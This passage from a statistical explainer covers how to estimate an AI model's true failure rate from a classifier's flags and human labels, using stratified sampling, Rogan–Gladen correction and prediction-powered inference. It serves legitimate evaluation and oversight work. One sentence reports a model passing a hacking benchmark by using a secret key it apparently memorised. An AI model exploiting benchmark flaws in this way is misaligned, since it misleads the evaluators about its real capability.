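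The allocation in the last row does no better than random sampling, even though people would find far more failures. With 4,000 labels on flagged transcripts, the evaluator would know precision very accurately, but the 1,000 labels on unflagged transcripts would turn up only about four failures that the classifier missed. The unflagged group is so large that a small uncertainty about its failure rate affects the estimate more than a large uncertainty about precision.

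Any other calculation that uses the labels must weight them too. In the 1,000 and 4,000 design, each flagged label represents 4.5 transcripts and each unflagged label represents about 24. Pooling the labels without weights would put the classifier's sensitivity at about 95% instead of 80%.

Mohl and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They built scanners to search transcripts for flaws in a benchmark, such as unclear answer formats. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each label by the inverse of the transcript's chance of selection. Reviewers confirmed 20 answer-format problems, of which the scanner built on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14. Its sensitivity was 70% before weighting but 25% after, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%.

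The interval is wide because it depends on a few missed cases, each with a large weight. In Cronin and Vickers's example, if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases, one case or none, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, 87% or 100%, and the estimated prevalence 17%, 15% or 13%, respectively. In the running example, one extra miss among the 4,000 labeled unflagged outputs raises the estimate by only 0.024 percentage points, because each label represents a much smaller share of all outputs.

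### Sampling by the classifier's score

A classifier's score can divide the transcripts into more than the two groups a flag gives. Suppose 300 of the 400 misses in the example have scores just below the threshold, in a band of 5,460 transcripts. The other 90,000 unflagged transcripts contain the remaining 100 misses. Labelling 1,000 flagged transcripts, 1,000 from the band and 3,000 from the rest would reduce the margin from ±0.24 to ±0.19 with the same 5,000 labels. An evaluator with several classifiers could instead group transcripts by their combination of flags. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022) extends the Begg and Greenes method to three screening tests in this way.

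The scores don't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes score-based strata for estimating how much rule-breaking content platforms miss, and points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but cannot bias it. The estimate uses only labels from people, and the scores only affect which items they label. The estimate is unbiased as long as the evaluator samples at random within each stratum and leaves no stratum out.

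The ideal number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, a rule known as Neyman allocation. In the example, this gives about 1,300 labels to the flagged group and 3,700 to the unflagged group. But the standard deviations depend on the failure rates, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) treats this as a learning problem and measures how far an allocation falls short of the best one possible if the standard deviations were known. A simpler approach is to label a few hundred transcripts first and use them to plan the rest. The table above suggests that a rough guess is good enough, provided the unflagged group gets plenty of labels.

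Importance sampling dispenses with groups and gives each output its own chance of selection, usually higher for higher scores. Each label then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the outputs into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and favour high-scoring outputs within it. The estimate is

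sum over strata of (stratum's share × average of [label × uniform chance / actual chance]),

where a label is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the uniform chance is what the output would have had under simple random sampling in its stratum. They rejected Neyman allocation because estimating the standard deviations would itself use up many labels.

They tested the method by estimating the error rates of six classifiers. For one that reads handwritten digits and is wrong 1% of the time, the method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of random sampling's. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. On another set of digits, however, importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, and adding strata reduced that to 2.2 times.

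Favouring high scores too strongly is risky. If a transcript has a one in 1,000 chance of selection and turns out to be a failure, it counts as 1,000 failures. In the running example, that label would add one percentage point to the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues measured this risk for Pinterest's daily samples. Pinterest chooses items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small floor so that every item has some chance of selection. The sampling works the same way whether a language model or a person labels the items. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

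In a simulation where about 0.5% of views went to violations, using the score to sample items made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though one sampled item in five was a violation. This happened because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. Dobi and colleagues also made the score less accurate, to imitate an out-of-date model. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the intervals grew by up to 63%.

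### Errors in the human labels

The formulas above treat each human label as correct. A wrong label on an unflagged transcript distorts the estimate especially badly, because each one stands for 24 transcripts in the design that labels 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged transcripts. If reviewers mistook ten harmless transcripts among the 4,000 unflagged ones for failures, an error rate of 0.25%, the estimate would rise by 0.24 points. That is as much as the whole margin of error, which does not account for labeling mistakes.

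Reviewers' errors bias the prevalence estimate in the same way as a classifier's. If reviewers recognise 95% of failures and label 0.5% of harmless transcripts as failures, a true rate of 2% gives an expected estimate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.005 × 98%, or 2.39%. Among the 4,000 unflagged transcripts, they would find about 16 of the 17 real misses and add about 20 false ones, so more than half of the apparent misses would be mistakes.

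A second reviewer can fix most of this with little work by rereading the 36 or so unflagged transcripts that the first reviewer called failures. The second reviewer should also read a random selection of the transcripts labelled harmless to find failures that the first reviewer overlooked, just as people need to check unflagged transcripts to find failures that the classifier missed.

Pinterest's data give some idea of how much a single reviewer's errors matter. Dobi and colleagues compared one trained reviewer with a majority vote of three, using policy experts' labels as the truth. In one policy area, the majority vote's false-positive rate was 1.9 percentage points lower and its sensitivity was 3.3 points higher. In another, the differences were 1.3 and 2.8 points. If a single reviewer added 1.9 points to the false-positive rate in the running example, the estimated prevalence would nearly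 double. The effect on randomly chosen transcripts would probably be smaller, since most are plainly harmless.

A high agreement rate on flagged outputs is weak evidence about labeling errors on unflagged ones. Schwinn and colleagues had outside annotators pass a ten-question quiz, then reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95%. That is accurate enough for estimating precision. A 5% labeling error rate on unflagged outputs would ruin an estimate of the failure rate, but the annotators' error rate there may be lower, because the reviewed labels were all on flagged responses, which are harder to judge than ordinary refusals.

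Some disagreements come from the definition of a failure rather than from mistakes. In one transcript that Mohl and colleagues examined, a model passed a hacking test by using a secret key it apparently remembered from its training data. The reviewer could not decide whether this was a flaw in the benchmark or fair use of public information, and rated it 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, below the 2 needed to count as a violation. Reviewers need a rule for such cases before they start. If borderline cases are common among the outputs the classifier didn't flag, the evaluator can calculate prevalence twice, once counting them as failures and once counting them as non-failures.

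Reviewers should also not see the classifier's verdict before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, some with suggestions from a language model. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to score the model, its F-measure on some categories rose by as much as 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a failure count, reviewers who defer to the classifier would confirm false flags and overlook misses, which would move the corrected estimate back towards the raw flagged share of 4.54%.

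Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the scanners' output for the test set but not for the earlier development set. Of the eight scanners (two models for each of four types of flaw), seven matched human labels more closely on the test set than on the development set, even though the researchers had tuned them on the development set. This could be because reviewers deferred to the scanners, but the evidence is weak because the two sets also contained different benchmarks.

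To keep the classifier's flags from influencing reviewers, an evaluator can shuffle flagged and unflagged transcripts into one queue and hide the flags. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's answers only after they had recorded their own. The comparison was still useful, because the model had caught some examples that the annotators had missed. An evaluator can likewise reveal the flags after the first labels are recorded, and keep the labels from before and after to see how often reviewers changed their minds and in which direction. Neither hiding the flags nor adding reviewers will help with failures that people cannot recognise.

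## Correcting the count with sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity determine what share of outputs a classifier will flag at a given prevalence, and the same relationship works in reverse. Rogan and Gladen set out the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. On the straight line given earlier, the expected flagged share is the false-positive rate plus J times the prevalence. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J therefore gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

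prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / J.

In the running example this is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.77 = 0.0154 / 0.77, or 2%, the true value.

The same calculation in numbers of transcripts shows why the divisor is J and not sensitivity. If all 100,000 transcripts were harmless, the classifier would flag 3,000 of them. Subtracting 3,000 from the 4,540 flags leaves 1,540, which is 60 too few, because the 2,000 failures cannot produce false flags. Dividing by 0.77 instead of 0.80 corrects for this and gives 2,000 failures.

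The share of failures in the labelled sample does not appear in the formula, so an evaluator can measure the error rates on a set that is half failures and apply them to a model that rarely fails. If the model's failure rate later drops to 1%, the classifier will flag 3.77% of its transcripts, and (0.0377 − 0.03) / 0.77 recovers the 1%. Lee and colleagues checked this in simulations that held true accuracy at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while corrections that need the same mix in both sets did not.

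The two error rates do have to carry over, and they must be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. These units are easy to mix up. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies a judge that monitors transaction agents, the available sensitivity, about 0.2, was a share of failure patterns, but the flagged share was a share of conversation turns. The corrected rates were three to six times the raw ones, a multiple the paper offers only as an order of magnitude.

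### Where the uncertainty comes from

The evaluator has to estimate all three inputs, and each adds its own error. Write f for the flagged share of N outputs, π for the prevalence, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ non-failures. Then

variance = [ f(1 − f)/N + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

The formula comes from the delta method, which uses how far the estimate moves when one input changes slightly. In the example, one extra percentage point in the flagged share raises the estimate by 1/J, or 1.30 points. One extra point of specificity raises it by (1 − π)/J, or 1.27 points, and one extra point of sensitivity lowers it by π/J, or only 0.026 points. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the formula is the sum of each squared effect times the variance of its input. Edwards and colleagues trace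 it to Rogan and Gladen's paper, which also has a shorter version for known error rates that keeps only the flagged-share term.

The correction divides by J to undo the shrinkage described earlier. This also divides the random error by J, so the variance grows by a factor of 1/J². That factor is 1.7 when J is 0.77, 4 when J is 0.5, and about 31 when J is 0.18, the value Fiedler measured for one judge on biology questions. In that case, the corrected intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. When J is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

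When failures are rare, an error in specificity matters far more than an error in sensitivity because specificity applies to many more transcripts. A one-point error in specificity miscounts 980 of the 98,000 harmless transcripts, while a one-point error in sensitivity miscounts 20 of the 2,000 failures. If the evaluator measured the example's specificity as 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 0.7% instead of 2%, and if they measured it as 98%, the rate would be 3.3%. Measuring sensitivity ten points too low or too high would only move the estimate to 2.3% or 1.8%.

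In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example, the validation study tested 221 people with HIV and only 32 without, though those 32 account for about 80% of the variance of the corrected prevalence. Testing 32 people with HIV and 221 without would have reduced the standard error from 3.7 percentage points to about 2.1.

### Three ways to spend the labels

Suppose first that people label 5,000 randomly chosen transcripts. About 100 will be failures and 4,900 harmless. The three terms inside the brackets are then, in order, 0.4, 5.7 and 0.6 millionths. Dividing their sum by 0.77² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.34 points, so the 95% margin is ±0.66 points.

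If the evaluator has 500 known failures and 500 known non-failures, the margin of error is ±1.9 points, almost as large as the estimate. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 99% of the variance, and the 500 known failures don't reduce it because they can only be used to estimate sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels better:

non-failures / failures = (1/f − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate).

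In the example, this ratio is 21.03 × √(0.03 / 0.20), or about 8.1, so 1,000 labels split into 109 failures and 891 non-failures. The margin falls to ±1.45 points. They suggest estimating the error rates that the rule needs from a pilot of, say, ten labels of each type.

| Design | Failures | Non-failures | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random labels | 100 | 4,900 | ±0.66 |
| 1,000 labels, even split | 500 | 500 | ±1.9 |
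| 1,000 labels, Lee and colleagues' rule | 109 | 891 | ±1.45 |

The rule uses the flagged share in place of the prevalence, on the assumption that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. Here the flagged share is more than twice the prevalence, so the rule gives a split with too many failures. The best split, 46 to 954, has a margin of ±1.42 points, so using the rule's split widens the margin very little. A rough pilot does little harm for the same reason.

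The 1,000-label designs also take more work than their label counts suggest, because someone has to find the failures first. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 109 failures means reading about 5,450 random transcripts, and finding 500 means reading about 25,000. Failures taken from the classifier's own flags can't be used to estimate its sensitivity, because it has caught all of them by construction. In practice, known failures tend to come from earlier investigations, from other models, or from prompts that people wrote to provoke them, and such failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. At low prevalence, this difference has only a small effect on the corrected rate. If the classifier caught 90% of the staged failures but only 80% of the real ones, a true rate of 2% would be estimated as 1.8%.

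Choosing non-failures takes more care, but they are easy to get because a random sample consists almost entirely of them. Using a set of borderline cases assembled to challenge the classifier would make the correction subtract too much, because the classifier would flag more of those than of ordinary transcripts.

In the first design, the evaluator could have got a smaller margin by ignoring the classifier. Reporting the share of the same 5,000 random outputs that people labelled as failures gives a margin of ±0.39 points, and the two-stratum estimator gives ±0.34. The Rogan–Gladen estimator does worse than both because it uses the labels only to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and does not use the 2% failure rate in the random sample.

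The estimator makes more sense when the labelled set cannot be used to estimate the failure rate directly, for example because it has an artificial mix of classes or dates from an earlier evaluation. An evaluator can label 5,000 transcripts once and reuse the classifier's error rates for twenty models, provided those rates are the same for all twenty.

### Confidence intervals

The margins above rely on a normal approximation that works poorly in small labelled samples. If the classifier flagged none of 50 labelled non-failures, the estimated specificity would be 100% and the formula would treat it as certain. Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed a better interval in 2014, and Lee and colleagues use it for language-model judges. It takes four steps:

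1. Add about 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged outputs to the unlabelled set (half of 1.96² each).
2. Add one correctly labelled and one wrongly labelled case to the failures in the labelled sample, and the same to the non-failures.
3. Recalculate the estimate and its standard error from these adjusted counts, and move the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [π × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − π) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀].
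4. Go 1.96 standard errors either side, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

The intervals for the three designs in the table are 1.3% to 2.7%, 0 to 3.7%, and 0.4% to 3.4%. The second interval, from the even split of 1,000 labels, includes 0, so we cannot rule out with that design that the model never fails.

Some software leaves out the uncertainty in the error rates. Ausvet's online calculator uses Rogan and Gladen's method for the estimate, and Ausvet states that the confidence limits assume sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. In the example, that assumption would give a margin of ±0.17 points whatever the size of the labelled sample. For the evaluator with 500 labels of each kind, the margin is eleven times as large when the uncertainty in the error rates is included.

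The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The evaluator resamples the unlabelled outputs with replacement, separately resamples the labelled ones the same way, and recalculates the corrected rate. They repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The evaluator needs to resample both data sets, as Edwards and colleagues and Fiedler do, or the interval will omit one source of error. If the evaluator fixed the numbers of labelled failures and non-failures in advance, each new labelled sample should keep those numbers, as in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*. The bootstrap does not solve the problem of the 50 unflagged non-failures, because every new sample would also have a specificity of 100%.

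Its main advantage is that it can handle outputs that are not independent. Suppose the 100,000 transcripts came from 1,000 prompts with 100 runs each. Some prompts would provoke many flags and others none, so the flagged share would vary more from one set of prompts to another than the formula implies. With a correlation of 0.1 between flags on the same prompt, the variance of the flagged share would be about 11 times as large (1 + 99 × 0.1). The margin with 5,000 random labels would grow from ±0.66 to about ±0.85 points, even if the classifier's errors in the labelled sample remained independent. Redrawing whole prompts, each with all its runs, captures this extra variance.

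*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a worked example. GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific papers as similar or not, and the researchers wanted to estimate the true share of similar pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, they redrew the 82 papers with replacement, pooled the pairs from the chosen papers, and calculated the flagged share. They then drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random, based on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar labelled pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. An evaluator can follow the same steps with prompts in place of papers. The procedure treats the 164 labelled pairs as independent, so if several came from one paper, the resulting interval would be somewhat too narrow. None of the 164 pairs had two human reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that they had to assume the same error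 rates for such pairs.

### When the correction is worth making

In the simulations described earlier, Lee and colleagues used 200 labels to measure the judge's error rates. Their rule for dividing the labels gave shorter intervals than an even split, including with 500 labels and with other error rates.

They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated each model's win rate with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, treating the users' votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's error rates and the other 90% as the test set. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

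Chen and colleagues got much wider intervals from a newer set of Arena votes, spanning 76 to 96 points even at 90% confidence. These intervals always contained the true value, as expected when they cover most of the possible range. Each comparison had fewer than 50 labels, and the judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. In their simulations with 20 labels, the estimate was also noticeably biased. When 10% of outputs are positive, a random sample of 20 labels contains two positives on average, but 12% of such samples contain none, which leaves sensitivity undefined.

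Since the correction needs human labels anyway, Lee and colleagues ask when it beats using those labels alone. They compare two uses of the same random labels: reporting the share of positives among them, or measuring the judge's error rates and correcting its count over an unlimited number of outputs. With many labels, the correction has the smaller variance when

π(1 − π) > [ (1 − π) × Sp(1 − Sp) + π × Se(1 − Se) ] / J².

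If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be better than the labels alone only when both exceed about 85%, and close to 85% only when prevalence is near one half. The running example's classifier meets the condition for prevalences between about 7% and 71%. At a prevalence of 2%, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.053, so the labels alone are better, consistent with the comparison of the three designs. For the correction to be better at 2% with the same sensitivity, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.9%.

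None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini, also one of the seven, did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. Individual users' votes partly reflect taste, which limits how well any judge can predict them. A judge that checks transcripts against a clear definition of failure could make fewer errors, and newer models may do better still. But the condition is harder to meet when failures are rare, because it requires very high specificity at low prevalence.

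The corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw flagged share, as the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed in a 2003 conference paper that Fiedler cites. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a correction that removes a small bias but adds a lot of variance makes the estimate worse on average.

In the running example, correction helps at a prevalence of 2%. The raw flagged share is off by 2.54 points, while the corrected rate with 500 labels of each kind is typically off by about 1 point. Correction would be the worse choice only with fewer than about 73 labels of each kind. At a prevalence of 10%, however, the classifier flags 10.7%, which is off by only 0.7 points. That is less than the corrected rate's typical error of 0.9 points with 500 labels of each kind.

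Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data by ranking six Chatbot Arena models by win rate and counting how often the full ranking was right. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores gave the right order in none of 100 splits of the votes, and the corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86 splits and the corrected scores in 46. When 40% of the votes were used to measure the error rates instead of 10%, the corrected scores were right more often, in 75 splits compared with 61 for the raw scores.

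Greiner's warning does not justify reporting the raw share by default, because an evaluator cannot know that the bias is small without some idea of the prevalence and the error rates. A wide corrected interval also shows how little the evaluator has learned from the labels, which the interval around the raw share does not show.

### Estimates below zero

The formula gives a negative prevalence whenever the flagged share is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. In the running example, this happens if the measured specificity is below 95.46%. With 500 labelled non-failures, the evaluator expects 15 false flags, but 23 or more would make the estimate negative, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

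A slightly negative estimate is therefore an ordinary result of sampling error and is compatible with a low failure rate. An estimate that falls below zero by much more than its margin of error suggests a mistake. Edwards and colleagues note that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed share at any prevalence, which may mean that the validation data do not apply to the study. For example, if an evaluator borrowed a specificity of 90% from another benchmark and the classifier then flagged only 4.54% of transcripts, the evaluator would know that the 90% is wrong for these transcripts.

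Many programs, including the code that Lee and colleagues supply, replace negative estimates with zero. This always brings a negative estimate closer to the truth, since a prevalence can't be negative. But averaging many such estimates gives a result that is too high, because truncation shrinks only the errors below the true value. If the true prevalence were 0.2% and the evaluator had 500 labels of each kind, more than two in five estimates would be negative, and the average after truncation would be about 0.5%, two and a half times the true rate.

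*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this pattern in 10,000 simulated surveys per scenario. The truncated estimator was too high when prevalence was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less. The untruncated estimator's bias was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario. Near the boundary, ordinary 95% intervals also contained the true prevalence too rarely. They did so in only 90% or 91% of the simulations with a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%.

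It is best to keep the untruncated estimate for further calculations and to show any truncation in the published result. Ausvet's calculator prints "<0" for a negative estimate, with a note that the estimate is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

A Bayesian analysis avoids negative values by starting from a probability distribution over prevalences between 0 and 1 and updating it with the data. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the Bayesian estimate had reasonable errors on the data sets where the Rogan–Gladen estimate needed truncating. The Bayesian estimate is still biased upward, however, because the average of a distribution that covers only positive values is positive even when the model never fails.

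### More than two classes

Evaluators often grade failures by severity or sort them by type. The correction then needs the probability of every possible label for each true class. These probabilities form an error matrix, also known as a confusion matrix. Suppose the 2,000 failures in the example consist of 1,500 minor and 500 serious ones, and the classifier sorts transcripts into three classes:

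| True class | Labelled harmless | Labelled minor | Labelled serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (98,000) | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Minor (1,500) | 22% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious (500) | 14% | 26% | 60% |

The classifier still flags 4,540 transcripts, but it labels 3,630 of them minor and 910 serious. To correct these counts, subtract the 2,500 and 500 false labels that 100,000 harmless transcripts would produce. What remains gives two equations:

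0.675 × minor + 0.235 × serious = 1,130

0.075 × minor + 0.595 × serious = 410.

Each coefficient is the rate at which the classifier gives a label to transcripts of the true class, minus the rate at which it gives that label to harmless transcripts. The solution is 1,500 minor and 500 serious failures. For any number of classes, the method is to multiply the observed shares by the inverse of the error matrix. The matrix's determinant takes the place of J, and equals J when there are two classes. If the classifier can hardly tell two classes apart, the determinant is close to zero and the estimates for those classes become erratic, even if the classifier separates both from harmless outputs very well.

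The number of independent error rates grows quickly with the number of classes, from six for three classes to thirty for six. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and tends to avoid the extremes. They estimated the error rates from 200 labelled papers and averaged the results over ten runs. There were 200 "accept" papers, and the average count was 156.5 before correction and 195 after. Correction did not improve the count for "strong accept", which had 50 papers and averaged 43.2 before correction and 57 after. Only about ten of the 200 labelled papers would have been in that grade. The corrected counts also varied much more between runs than the raw ones. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare classes, or assuming that the judge only confuses neighbouring grades.

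The correction can also be extended to error rates that depend on a visible feature, such as length. If the classifier raises more false alarms on long transcripts, and the labelled set has a smaller share of them than the evaluation, the specificity estimated from the labelled set will be too high for the evaluation. Lee and colleagues propose estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's count, and averaging the resulting rates, weighted by group size. This step isn't necessary when the labels come from a random sample of the same outputs, because the overall error rates already reflect the right mix of lengths.

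### Using the whole range of scores

Machine-learning researchers call the estimation of class shares quantification, and they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator the adjusted count, following Forman. They have also looked for ways to use the classifier's scores, which contain more information than its flags.

One use is to choose a better threshold. The stricter setting described earlier, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.2%, cuts the margin with 500 labels of each kind from ±1.9 to ±1.3 points, and the margin with 5,000 random labels from ±0.66 to ±0.55, because false positives cause most of the uncertainty when failures are rare. Anyone choosing by J would reject this setting, because its J is only 0.59.

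The evaluator may not know in advance which threshold is best. Forman's Median Sweep calculates an adjusted count at many thresholds and takes the median. Continuous Sweep, a successor described by Kloos (2023), fits smooth curves to each class's scores and takes the mean of the adjusted counts over a range of thresholds chosen to keep the error small. In three simulation studies, it beat the other methods based on adjusted counts, including Median Sweep.

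Marco Saerens and colleagues published another approach in 2002, which corrects the average of the classifier's probabilities. In the running example, that average was still 1.73% after the true rate had fallen to 1%. The Saerens method treats 1.73% as the new prevalence, recalculates every transcript's probability by Bayes' rule, and averages again. The first pass gives 1.55%, the second gives 1.43%, and further passes bring the estimate down to 1%. This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. With flags alone, it gives the same estimate as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, provided that estimate lies between 0 and 1. With a full range of scores it can be more precise, but the initial probabilities must be well calibrated, and many safety classifiers don't supply such probabilities.

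*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* introduces a Bayesian method, Precise Quantifier, that does not take the probabilities at face value. It sorts the labelled outputs by score into eight bins of equal size and learns what share of failures, and what share of non-failures, falls in each. The expected share of unlabelled outputs in a bin is then

prevalence × (share of failures in the bin) + (1 − prevalence) × (share of non-failures in the bin).

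The method estimates the prevalences that best fit all eight observed shares together, allowing for uncertainty in the shares learned from the labels. With two bins, flagged and unflagged, the equation is the familiar bias formula. The bins depend only on the order of the scores, so the estimates don't change if the classifier exaggerates all its probabilities.

The researchers compared Precise Quantifier with eleven other methods, including the adjusted count and the Saerens method, on simulated data and on real tasks such as classifying reviews. Precise Quantifier usually gave the narrowest intervals that still contained the true prevalence often enough. The Saerens method came second, though its point estimates were often slightly more accurate.

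These results may not carry over to safety evaluations. Precise Quantifier's advantage appeared when the labelled set was more than half the size of the unlabelled one, and it shrank as that ratio fell. In the running example the ratio is one to twenty. The tests also spread prevalence evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of them resembled a search for rare failures. The method also makes stronger assumptions than the adjusted count, which only requires the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both data sets. Precise Quantifier requires the scores within each class to follow the same distribution. If a new model's failures scored lower than before, but still above the threshold, this would distort Precise Quantifier's estimate without affecting the adjusted count.

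## Correcting the count with measured disagreements, and choosing a method

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses labelled transcripts only to measure the classifier's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead uses them to measure the difference between the classifier's estimate of the failure rate and the labelled rate, then subtracts that difference from the classifier's estimate over all outputs.

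### Subtracting the average gap

Score a flag or a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. For each labelled transcript, subtract the human label from the classifier's label. The result is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 when the two agree. The PPI estimate is

prevalence = flagged share − average of (classifier's label − human label).

In the running example, a random sample of 5,000 transcripts contains 147 false flags and 20 misses on average. The average gap is therefore (147 − 20) / 5,000, or 2.54 percentage points. Subtracting it from the 4.54% flag rate gives the true failure rate of 2%.

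If the labelled sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is. On average, the classifier flags the same share of outputs in the sample as in the full set, so the two shares cancel and leave the failure rate among the human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and extended it to medians and regression coefficients. They note that for a simple average it is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

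The variance, with n labelled transcripts and N in total, is

variance = f(1 − f)/N + (share of disagreements − average gap²)/n.

People and the classifier disagree on 3.34% of transcripts in the example (2.94% false flags and 0.4% misses), so the second bracket is 0.0334 − 0.0254², or 0.0328, compared with 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, for human labels alone. PPI's 95% margin is therefore ±0.52 points, while the same labels without the classifier give ±0.39. PPI's margin is wider because false flags outnumber failures, so their number varies more from sample to sample.

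The size of the gap is a poor guide to the margin of error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which put its rate 4 points too low and implies about 200 labelled items. If those items were a random sample, PPI would raise the rate by 4 points, but the 24 disagreements would give a margin of at least ±4.8 points.

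PPI does well when the classifier is accurate and the category is common. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with PPI, and 449 without it, to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. As a rule of thumb, PPI beats labels alone when precision exceeds the failure rate among unflagged outputs by more than 50 percentage points. When failures are rare, more than half of the flags must therefore be genuine, but only 35% are in the example. With the same sensitivity, the example's classifier would need a false-positive rate below about 1.5% to meet this condition. The stricter threshold described earlier, with 60% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, would meet it and reduce PPI's margin to ±0.36.

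### Weighting the adjustment

The PPI formula can also be written as

prevalence = failure rate in the labelled sample + (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the labelled sample).

In this form, the estimate starts from the human labels and adjusts for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the 5,000 labelled transcripts include 247 flagged ones instead of the expected 227. The sample probably also has too many failures, about 107 instead of 100, so the human labels alone would give a prevalence of 2.14%. PPI subtracts the full 0.4-point excess in the flag rate and gets 1.74%. This overcorrects, because only about a third of the extra flagged transcripts are failures.

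Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledged that PPI can do worse than labels alone, and added a weight, λ:

prevalence = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The value that minimises the variance is the covariance between human and classifier labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the classifier's labels. For yes-or-no labels this is

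λ = π(1 − π) × J / [(1 + n/N) × f(1 − f)],

where π is the prevalence. In the example it is 0.0196 × 0.77 / (1.05 × 0.0433), or about 0.33. In the sample with 247 flags, PPI++ subtracts a third of the excess and gets 2.01%.

Apart from the factor of 1.05, λ is precision minus the failure rate among unflagged transcripts, or 35.2% − 0.4%. It is also proportional to J, so both are zero for a useless classifier, whose flagged and unflagged transcripts fail at the same rate. No adjustment is best in that case, because an excess of flags in the sample doesn't imply an excess of failures. If a program flagged 4.54% of transcripts at random, PPI would still be right on average, but its margin would grow to ±0.71 points, while PPI++ would keep the ±0.39 of the labels alone.

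### What 5,000 labels can achieve

Fiedler shows that the same formula gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator when λ is 1/J, which is 1.30 in the example. The methods can then be compared on one scale.

| Method | λ | 95% margin (points) | Random labels needed for the same margin without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | ±0.39 | 5,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.33 | ±0.33 | 6,700 |
| PPI | 1 | ±0.52 | 2,800 |
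| Rogan–Gladen | 1.30 | ±0.66 | 1,700 |
| Two-stratum, 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged | – | ±0.24 | 13,300 |

The first four rows use the same 5,000 random labels. Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the classifier, and Rogan–Gladen wastes about two-thirds of the labelling work. An evaluator with a random labelled sample should therefore work out the margin for the labels alone before reporting a corrected figure.

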